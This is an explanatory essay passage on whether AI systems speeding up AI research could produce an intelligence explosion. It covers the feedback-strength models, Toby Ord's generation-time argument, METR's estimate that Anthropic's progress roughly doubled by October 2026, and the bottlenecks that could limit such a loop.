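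The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Eth and Davidson consider a future in which AI does all the research, so doubling AI's output doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when AI does only part of it. A feedback loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

### The length of each round

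These equations treat the feedback as continuous. In practice, developers must design, train and test a model before it can help them with the next one. Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the length of each round the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the generation time determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the gains are. The total can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time, and if their combined gains have no upper limit.

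Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, the first takes 12 months to build, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The build times (12 + 6 + 3 + …) add up to 24 months, at which point capability would become infinite. If no generation can take less than a month, progress would speed up for about two years and then settle at one doubling a month, which is ordinary exponential growth again, but at about 4,000-fold a year.

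Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. AI can redesign the software around a model within seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slow ones don't keep up. The path he finds most plausible is a period of acceleration, then faster exponential growth, then a plateau. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even research that ran only ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

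Ord's result also limits what measurements of L can establish, because L may be above 1 over the range researchers can observe and fall below 1 later, or the reverse. A measured value above 1 would be evidence for an explosion, but not proof that one was under way.

### What AI companies have measured

Until November 2026, most figures on AI's part in AI research came from AI companies. According to InfoCom, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August while people supervised only the general direction, up from 1% in March. Both figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. It calls this an automated research intern, and people still direct the work.

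Cunningham and colleagues cite two more company figures. The amount of code that the average Anthropic engineer merges into the company's products each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how fast research is going. If AI did 26% of the work and saved people all the time they used to spend on it, they could finish about 35% more in the same hours, assuming research needs the different kinds of work in fixed proportions. A share that rose 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, so much of that growth may reflect the low starting point. Code is also a poor measure of output, as Demirer and colleagues' figures on releases showed.

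Surveys are no more reliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, while the median estimate of the gain in speed was 3-fold. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

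METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

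METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole sped up only about twofold, so such answers are a poor measure of the pace of research.

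Anthropic's own published estimates of the acceleration had stayed below twofold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports them as at least 1.5-fold in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. The acceleration is therefore much harder to see from outside.

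It is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis by the company.

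METR said its figure might be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress can also speed up without AI helping to build AI. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which could give a one-time boost.

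### A faster pace without a runaway

METR's doubling is good evidence that the loop exists, but a loop well below the threshold can double the pace. Suppose people produce one unit of progress. The better AI that results adds L units, which lead to another L², and so on. As long as L is below 1, the sum 1 + L + L² + … equals 1/(1 − L). In the model with λ/β at 1, this is how many times faster capability eventually grows than it would without help from AI. If L is 0.5, the pace doubles and then rises no further.

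If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it raised the pace 1.8-fold, which corresponds to an L of about 0.44. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a similar value, 0.56, though both numbers are rough. L would be higher than 0.44 if the latest models had not yet had their full effect, and lower if METR's baseline period was unusually slow.

The technologist and author Ramez Naam reached a lower figure in September. He argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same thing by strength, L is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should have sped up progress by only 11 to 25%. METR's lower limit for the whole acceleration is 30%, so Naam's estimate now looks somewhat too low for Anthropic, at least if most of the speed-up came from AI. He warned that he could be wrong and that forecasters had often underestimated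 AI.

Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration yet, but METR's report contradicts this for one company. His other arguments, which noahpinion summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, hold up better. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that further progress will take exponentially more computing and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit has cost more than the last. Higher spending could therefore account for part of any speed-up.

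The threshold matters less than this debate often implies, because the pace rises steeply as L approaches it. Progress is twice as fast at 0.5, four times as fast at 0.75 and ten times as fast at 0.9, so a small error in L greatly changes any forecast. After METR's report, several forecasters brought forward their dates for superhuman AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of their reactions, thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but worries that some people are treating it as the baseline.

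### What could hold the loop back

The most immediate limit is computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers with the same chips would produce far more ideas than they could test. Eth and Davidson reply that better methods also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments over time. AI researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

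One small test suggests that extra AI labour soon yields little further progress. Cunningham and another team at METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell more slowly. The test covered a single task, and the agents' cost curve came from one run. A better model might also get much further.

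AI may also improve only some parts of the process, which creates the same kind of bottleneck as in other industries. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until a part that AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the cost. The acceleration can resume only once AI can improve that part too.

Some methods for building AI help only when developers use a lot of computing power. If most progress has come from such methods, finding better ones would stop helping until developers had more chips. But the evidence comes from years when computing power grew rapidly, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount. AI that did not expect more chips might look for those methods instead.

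More chips require factories, electricity and money. Better AI can attract the money, much as in Kurzweil's second feedback loop, but construction takes time. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Eth and Davidson's software loop avoids these constraints as long as better methods alone are enough to sustain the acceleration.

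Training time is harder to avoid. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient methods to make each generation's training run shorter than the last. But developers can use an efficiency gain either to train the same model faster or to train a better one in the same time. The more of the gain they use for speed, the less each new generation improves. METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this finding.

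Even a loop that overcomes these limits might improve only some abilities. AI research has many tasks with quick, clear scores, such as making a training run cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a self-sustaining acceleration more likely in programming, mathematics and similar fields than in all fields at once. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated.

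The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the approach that worked in mathematics, where persistent AI systems found many results that people had missed, will soon work in AI research itself. Progress on a narrow goal could also help other fields. For example, an AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help where data are scarce. But faster AI research would not by itself shorten real-world tests such as long drug trials.
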